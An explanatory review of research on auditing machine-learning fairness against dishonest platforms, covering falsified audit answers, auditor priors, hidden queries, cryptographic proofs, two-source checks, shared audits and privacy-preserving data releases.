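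A dishonest platform can instead choose a model that is harder to audit, and Godinot and colleagues measured how much accuracy it would lose. They compared the best model in the most accurate class with the best model in the class hardest to audit. The difference in accuracy was under 1% in every case except decision trees and linear models on StudentPerf. This small difference means little for linear models on the larger datasets, because all of their settings were easy to audit. Gradient-boosted trees are the worrying case, because their capacity ranged from low to very high on StudentPerf and AdultIncome with almost no loss of accuracy.

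The 1% loss in accuracy comes from choosing a flexible class, though, not from using the freedom it gives. A bank that fully used a diameter of 1.8 would accept nearly everyone in one group and reject nearly everyone in the other, which would reduce its accuracy by far more than 1%. Such models are included in the diameter because the auditor in this framework knows nothing about what a sensible answer looks like.

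### Answers falsified during the audit

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues give the auditor that missing knowledge and consider the second threat, in which the platform receives all the queries at once, recognises them as an audit, and may answer with a different model from the one it uses for its users.

The auditor prior is the set of models that the auditor can reasonably expect, given what she knows about the task. She checks whether the platform's answers are fair, meaning that the parity gap is zero, and whether they come from a model in this set. A platform looks dishonest if its answers are fair but don't come from an expected model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest platform's model is always in the set, so the auditor never accuses an honest platform. They also assume that the set contains at least one fair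 model, since otherwise she could condemn the platform without an audit.

They use this to give a very short proof that a prior known to the platform always fails. The platform knows which models are fair, because the fairness measure is public. If it also knows which models the auditor expects, it can look for a model that is both fair and expected, and by assumption one exists. It answers with that model and passes both checks. The result applies to any public prior, including a public benchmark dataset. It also gives another explanation of the problem with a declared hypothesis class, since the platform knows what it declared.

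The auditor therefore needs private information. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect her own labelled data, such as posts that a moderation system clearly ought to let through. She expects a model to make few mistakes on these data and flags a platform whose model makes more than a set number.

To calculate how often this works, they treat each set of answers as a point in space. The expected models form a ball of radius τ around the true labels, and the fair models form a flat surface at distance δ from those labels. A dishonest platform moves its real answers to the nearest point on the surface, and the auditor catches it if that point is outside the ball. If the platform's real model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the chance of detection with n queries is

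P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) · [ ∫₀^arccos(δ/τ) sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ],

where Wₙ is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. (The published theorem has a minus sign in front of the last term, which can give probabilities above 1. The volumes in the paper's own proof require a plus. A lower bound that the paper derives from the theorem has the same fault.)

Detection is impossible if δ is zero, meaning the labelled data are perfectly fair. The fair surface then passes through the centre of the ball, and moving an answer onto it never takes it further from the labels. Detection is certain if δ equals τ, because the ball only touches the surface and almost every falsified set of answers lands outside the ball. When δ is half of τ, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of detection with three queries and 61% with eleven.

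This rapid rise is partly due to geometry. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the formula in effect assumes an honest model that only just meets the auditor's standard and would fail it with any further mistakes. A real platform's model may meet the standard by a wider margin.

### How much a platform can hide

The experiments do not rely on this assumption. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured concealable unfairness, the largest parity gap a platform can hide before the auditor flags it as dishonest. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, a small neural network predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the gap was between men and women. On ACSEmployment, a dataset drawn from US census data, they used the 2018 records for Minnesota. Two kinds of model predicted who had a job, and the gap was between people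 recorded as "white alone" and everyone else.

The falsified answers came from four existing methods that developers normally use to make a model fairer. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, usually the whole original gap. The number of wrong answers rose, but even unmanipulated models gave answers that differed from 10% to 20% of the labels, depending on the task, so a higher count is not suspicious by itself.

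They then set the auditor's limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task and increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 queries. For the "smiling" label, the concealable gap fell to zero. For the other CelebA attribute and both employment models, it levelled off above zero, so even a large audit set often left part of the gap hidden.

The auditor's error limit depends on label noise, the part of the labels that no model could predict from the inputs. A smile is usually plain to see, so good models have similarly low error rates and the auditor can set a tight limit. Age, sex and the other census features leave doubt about who has a job, so the limit has to allow for the mistakes an unmanipulated model would make.

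Suppose an auditor queries 500 people in each of two groups and accepts up to 20% wrong answers, while the platform's real model gets 15% wrong. The platform can change 50 answers without exceeding the limit, even if all 50 were correct. If they all fall in one group, the gap between the groups moves by 10 points. With ten times as many queries, the platform can change ten times as many answers, and the gap still moves by 10 points. More queries reduce chance variation in the error count but don't reduce the difference between the model's error rate and the limit.

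### Where the premises are weak

The limit in these experiments is also stricter than the theory allows. It would flag an honest platform whose model is less accurate than the best one available, although the theory assumes this never happens. A looser limit would protect such platforms but would also let dishonest ones hide more.

The auditor may also be unable to tell honest fair answers from manipulated ones. The falsified answers came from ordinary methods for repairing unfair models. A company that applied such a method for all its users, and accepted some loss of accuracy, would send the auditor the same answers as a company that applied it only to her. If the repair reduced accuracy enough, she would flag both companies. The test is also most powerful when the labels are unfair, which is when an honest company has the most reason to depart from them.

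In his thesis, Godinot argues that an audit's criteria and procedure should be as transparent as possible, so that companies know what the law expects of them, and he acknowledges that a deceptive company can exploit this transparency. A regulator could publish the measure and the permitted gap while keeping her labelled data private, but a company she accuses will want to see the evidence, and once she shows it, the prior is no longer private.

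The premises of the first framework are no easier to meet. Consistency is a reasonable assumption for a credit model that stays fixed between versions, but many online services retrain constantly, and an honest update can make their answers inconsistent. The auditor's second round of queries must also look like ordinary use, or the platform can give her different answers from everyone else. She can't verify the declared hypothesis class from outside, and a real service surrounds its model with filters and business rules that don't belong to any simple class.

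*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) rejects the second threat as a starting point. It assumes that companies will avoid outright fabrication, because false outputs could bring severe penalties, and will prefer methods they can describe vaguely as "post-processing" or "model search". That is plausible where regulators can impose such penalties, but penalties deter only if someone can discover the lie, which is the problem the Rennes papers address.

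### Hiding the questions

Some later work tries to keep the queries secret as well as the labels. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

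Their protocol uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. The auditor and the platform first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The platform answers all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random sample. The platform doesn't learn which inputs she chose, and she sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

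Without such protection, a platform can hide one percentage point of unfairness in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, by changing just two answers. To catch this, the auditor includes canaries, which are inputs whose genuine answers she already knows, for example from querying the platform as an ordinary user. She detects the manipulation if the platform changes its answer to a canary.

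Godinot and colleagues calculated how likely an auditor with 50 canaries is to catch a platform trying to hide half of the gap between groups. For racial differences on COMPAS, the chance rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% with hidden queries. On HateDay, a set of social media posts in which the smaller language group makes up about 8%, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. When one group is small, each changed answer shifts that group's rate a lot, so the platform needs to change only a few.

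The near doubling depends on how cautious the platform is. The theorem gives a number of changes sufficient to pass reliably, not the minimum needed. In all seven settings tested, the calculated changes remove the platform's entire gap when the queries are hidden, but only half of it in the ordinary audit. A platform that accepted some risk of failing could change fewer answers, and the advantage would shrink. The protocol does guarantee that the platform can't repair only the inputs the auditor will look at.

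The choice of candidates is also a weak point, because both sides know the list. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that controls the audit sample can assemble one that looks representative and fair even when its full data are neither. It recommends larger samples and access to the whole dataset.

### Proofs and fuller access

Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a platform prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. The platform publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights while keeping them secret, and then proves that its answers came from the committed model or that the model meets a fairness condition. Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues developed such a proof for the fair training of decision trees in 2023, and Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed a protocol in 2024 for audits that reveal neither data nor models.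 In principle, these proofs remove the need for a prior, because the auditor no longer has to guess whether an answer is genuine.

However, a proof about a sealed model is of little use if the platform gives users a different one. Olive Franzese and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by certifying fairness on the data a model receives in use. All of these methods need the platform's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Godinot's thesis describes them as very intrusive for the company and not yet adopted. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

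Godinot and colleagues concluded from their 2024 theorem that regulators should get more than black-box access or require certificates of this kind. Stephen Casper and colleagues reached a similar view on broader grounds that year in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, arguing that auditors also need a model's weights and internal workings, along with documents, code and training data. Also in 2024, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because it protects trade secrets and is easy to standardise. They proposed deciding case by case how much more to grant.

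Neither position treats queries as always sufficient, so the two are closer than they sound. The Rennes theorems help show when queries fall short. Queries can work well for a simple model, or for a task with clear labels and a private test set. They offer little protection when the model can fit any data or when honest models often disagree with the labels.

Even full access does not let an auditor detect every manipulation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* considers a company that trains many equally good models and keeps the one that suits it. An auditor with the code and training data could detect weights edited by hand, but not this kind of selection, because rerunning the code would produce the same model. To detect it, she would also need a record, made before training began, of how the company planned to choose.

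## Comparing sources, sharing audits and releasing data

Garcia Bourrée has also studied where auditors get their evidence. Regulators commonly ask platforms to open an Audit API, through which the regulators' programs can request exactly the data an audit needs. This is convenient, but the platform controls the API and can tell that anyone using it is an auditor, so a dishonest platform knows when to falsify its answers.

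### A second source

In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proposed that the auditor also collect some data from the public website as an ordinary user would, and check whether the API's answers match it. ("Fairwashed" means made to look fairer than it is.) The auditor usually collects this data by scraping, which means using a program to read the pages automatically.

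Scraping can't simply replace the API, because websites limit how fast a visitor can load pages and try to block bots, and the public pages may not show what the auditor wants to know. The auditor needs a proxy, a rule that predicts from the public data what the API should answer. Some proxies are exact. For example, if a video site shows the views and the pay per view of every video, the auditor can calculate each creator's earnings. Arun Dunna and colleagues used a looser proxy when they studied which YouTube videos lose their advertising income. They took the topics of banned or quarantined Reddit forums as a sign of what YouTube would find controversial.

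The paper's main theorem concerns exact proxies. If the auditor can verify every API answer from public data, she can also work out those answers herself, so she can fully verify only an API she doesn't need. If the proxy is no better than chance, the platform can always falsify its answers without being caught. The theorem doesn't account for the effort of collecting public data, however. To reconstruct one creator's earnings, the auditor has to scrape all of that creator's videos, so an API she could do without may still save her a great deal of work.

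### Telling falsified answers from noise

With an exact proxy, one contradiction proves that something is wrong. Other proxies make mistakes, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues only sketched how an auditor can use them. They observed that a proxy with few errors may still reveal some violations, and simulated one with the Census Income dataset. A simple calculation shows when such a proxy could also expose falsified answers.

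Suppose the answers are yes or no, the second source is wrong at a rate e, and the platform falsifies a share f of its API answers. If the two happen independently, the sources disagree at the rate

e + f(1 − 2e).

With a noise rate of 5.8%, an auditor who compares 127 answers should expect about seven mismatches from an honest platform. She would see 13 or more only about 3% of the time, so she can treat that many as grounds for suspicion. If the platform falsifies 10% of its answers, she should expect about 19 mismatches and will find at least 13 about 94% of the time.

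Manipulation is detectable when the extra mismatches it causes, n·f(1 − 2e) for n comparisons, clearly exceed the ordinary variation in the noise, which is about √(n·e(1 − e)). The extra mismatches grow faster with n than this variation does, so more comparisons help unless e reaches one half, where the second source is no better than a coin toss.

But the auditor must know the noise rate. If it is really 12%, an honest platform will produce about 15 mismatches and she will wrongly accuse it. She can't learn the rate from the audit, because the platform might have caused any mismatch there. The test is also weak against a platform that needs to change only a few answers. As the later work on hidden queries showed, changing two answers can hide a percentage point of unfairness in an audit of 400 people. At 5.8% noise, the auditor expects 23 mismatches among 400 answers and would not notice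 two more.

### Dividing the queries

The auditor has a limited number of queries. She can ask the API about one more case, which improves her fairness estimate, or she can also scrape the data needed to check the answer, which uses more of her queries but may reveal that the platform is lying. The answers she checks also count towards the fairness estimate, so checking them is useful even if the platform turns out to be honest.

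Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors tried this on a simulated video platform with 1,000 creators. The platform paid a third of them $0.10 per view and the rest $0.01. The regulator required the more popular creator to earn more in over 80% of pairs. The true figure was 77.6%, but the platform could make it appear to be above 80% by understating the earnings of a fifth of the favoured creators in its API. The regulator had about 200 queries and used 46% of them on the API alone. This gave the regulator a 96% chance of finding at least one contradiction, with a 10% margin of error on the fairness estimate.

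That result depended on an exact proxy. With a noisy one, a single contradiction would prove nothing, and the regulator would have to use more of her queries to check answers. All the experiments were simulations, so they don't show how noisy the comparison would be on a real service.

All of this assumes that the scraped data are genuine. A platform that recognises the scraper can show it the same falsified answers as the API, so the two sources will match. A mismatch doesn't prove that the platform meant to deceive either, since a faulty API would also produce one.

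### Sharing answers between auditors

Query limits are a problem even when the platform is honest. An auditor who checks a bank's model for bias by sex, then by race, then by age normally starts again each time, though a single answer can serve all three checks because the applicant's file records all three attributes. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, presented at the AI conference ECAI in 2024, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, including Garcia Bourrée and Le Merrer, calculated how much auditors gain by working together. Each auditor checks the demographic parity gap for one attribute and has her own supply of queries. The auditors may only pool their answers afterwards, or also agree beforehand on what to ask.

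Suppose an auditor checks an attribute that 10% of people have by sending 500 queries, 250 for people with the attribute and 250 for people without it. A colleague checking an unrelated attribute sends another 500, which will include about 50 people with the first attribute and 450 without it. If answers vary equally within both groups, adding the colleague's data reduces the first auditor's typical error by 23%, compared with 29% if she had doubled her own queries.

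De Vos and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets: Folktables (5,916,565 records from US census data), German Credit (1,000 records) and the COMPAS data published by ProPublica (6,172 records). They trained no models and treated the outcomes recorded in each dataset as the platform's answers. When two auditors collaborated, their average error fell by between 17.4% and 24.6%, and coordinating their queries made little difference.

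With more auditors, coordination began to make the audits less accurate. The coordinated auditors divided the population by every combination of their attributes and sent the same number of queries to each. Two attributes give four combinations, and five give 32. Suppose five auditors with 500 queries each check five unrelated attributes, and each attribute splits the population 80 to 20. The most common combination then contains a third of the population but gets only 78 of the 2,500 queries. A random sample would have given it about 820. Under the same assumption of equal variation, the auditors' error is about 60% larger than if each had chosen her own queries and shared the answers.

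In the tests, the error of auditors who only shared kept falling as their number grew from one to five. With coordination, the error fell at first, then levelled off or rose, most clearly on Folktables. De Vos and colleagues also proved that the error grows without limit if the largest combination always keeps at least 1/(2m) of the population, where m is the number of auditors. That condition held for all 31 possible selections of attributes in each dataset.

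The problem is the equal allocation of queries, not coordination itself. Auditors would do better than by sharing alone if they gave more queries to the combinations that are large or have varied answers, but they would need to know in advance how much the answers vary. Random queries with shared answers did nearly as well without that knowledge.

Separate agencies may find even that difficult, because legal procedures often restrict what they can share. De Vos and colleagues cite one possible way around this, a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice let a competition authority consider breaches of data-protection law.

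### Releasing data once

An auditor can make many queries and still ask about the wrong people. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, call this population bias. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Its true parity gap between men and women was 0.01. They then audited it with data from each of the other states. The estimate was off by 0.13 on average, and data from six states, including Nebraska and Utah, would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model.

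They also proved that the error can be as large as the difference between the two populations. For example, a model might discriminate only against a type of customer the platform doesn't have. If a tenth of the auditor's invented profiles are of that type, she can measure a gap of ten percentage points even though no real customer is affected.

P2NIA (Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing) avoids this by using the platform's own data. The auditor names the protected group and the number of records she wants. The platform runs its model on some of its customers' files and produces records containing a profile, the true outcome and the model's decision. It then adds random noise to these records, or uses them to generate artificial ones with similar statistics, and releases the result once. The auditor calculates the fairness measure from this dataset and sends no queries, so the platform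 doesn't have to maintain an API.

The privacy guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what the platform releases. For a procedure M, a dataset Q, any person x and any set of possible releases S,

P[M(Q without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(Q) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, leaving someone out can make a given release at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the value in the main experiments, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the protection is weak. The researchers note that values up to 10 occur in practice and that Apple has reported using 4 and 8.

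In the simplest version, the platform keeps each entry with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1),

where k is the number of values the entry can take, and otherwise replaces it at random. The auditor knows p and can correct the totals for the noise. The formula protects one column at a time, so the platform has to divide ε among the columns to protect a whole record. The records in Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census that the researchers used in their tests, have 14 columns, including the outcome and the model's decision. If the platform divides a total of 10 equally, each column gets about 0.71, and a yes-or-no entry stays unchanged only 67% of the time. Without the division, the platform would change about one such entry in 22,000 and release near-copies of real files.

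The other two versions, called MST and AIM, generate artificial records. The platform measures how small groups of columns vary together, adds noise to those measurements, and draws new records that fit them. It includes the combinations of protected group, outcome and decision that the fairness measures depend on.

At ε = 10, the estimates came close to the model's real parity gap on both Adult and Folktables, even with fairly small samples. The artificial records also gave much more accurate estimates than an ordinary black-box audit on two other fairness measures, which compare the model's errors between groups. The noisy records matched the black-box audit or did only somewhat better. The estimates got worse with stronger privacy, and on Folktables the estimates from artificial records became unstable at intermediate values of ε.

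The black-box audit in this comparison was a weak baseline because its auditor drew each attribute independently and at random from its possible values. A real auditor would at least avoid implausible profiles, such as a teenager with a long career. The Californian experiment is better evidence of population bias because it used real people from other states.

P2NIA doesn't prevent a platform from releasing dishonest data. The platform chooses the files, runs the model and adds the noise, so it could attach fairer decisions to the records than its customers received. The auditor can't check a released record against the website, because the record describes an artificial person who has no account there. She also can't use the private labelled data that serve as her prior in Garcia Bourrée's other work, because she no longer chooses the inputs.

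### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What the auditor receives | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources | API answers and some scraped data | That the platform treats her scraper as an ordinary user, and that she knows the noise rate |
| Shared audits | Answers from several auditors | Every answer |
| P2NIA | One dataset from the platform | The choice of records, the decisions in them and the privacy procedure |

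Only the two-source audit is designed to detect answers that the platform has falsified. Auditors who share answers get a more precise estimate, but if those answers were falsified, it is an estimate of the wrong number. They could instead share their comparisons between the two sources. With 5.8% noise and 5% of answers falsified, one auditor with 127 comparisons detects the manipulation about 54% of the time, and two auditors who pool 254 comparisons detect it about 82% of the time.

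### Partners and outside use

Most of the documented interest in these methods comes from people who helped develop them. Rottembourg, who co-authored all three papers on sources, sharing and released data, has led REGALIA, an Inria project that builds auditing tools for regulators. PEReN, the French state partner in Godinot's thesis, has no authors on those papers, but it is listed as an affiliation on the auditor-prior paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, as is EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne.

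The link with EPFL goes back to at least November 2023, when Garcia Bourrée presented an early version of the work on shared audits at a joint workshop in Lyon. Her publication list also includes papers with EPFL's Anne-Marie Kermarrec on tracing leaked graphs.

Sébastien Gambs and Hadrien Lautraite of the Université du Québec à Montréal co-wrote *P2NIA*. Gambs had earlier co-written *Washing The Unwashable*, a 2022 paper on detecting when a company explains an unfair model with a simpler, deceptively fair one.

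No regulator appears to have published an audit that uses any of the three methods, and no outside group appears to have tested one on a real platform. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) independently reviewed nine recent audit methods and listed P2NIA among those that don't resist data forging. In data forging, a company designs its training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but behaves differently on new data. One model in their experiments was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data. Nicolas Papernot, one of Luck's co-authors, also worked with Gambs on *Washing The Unwashable*.
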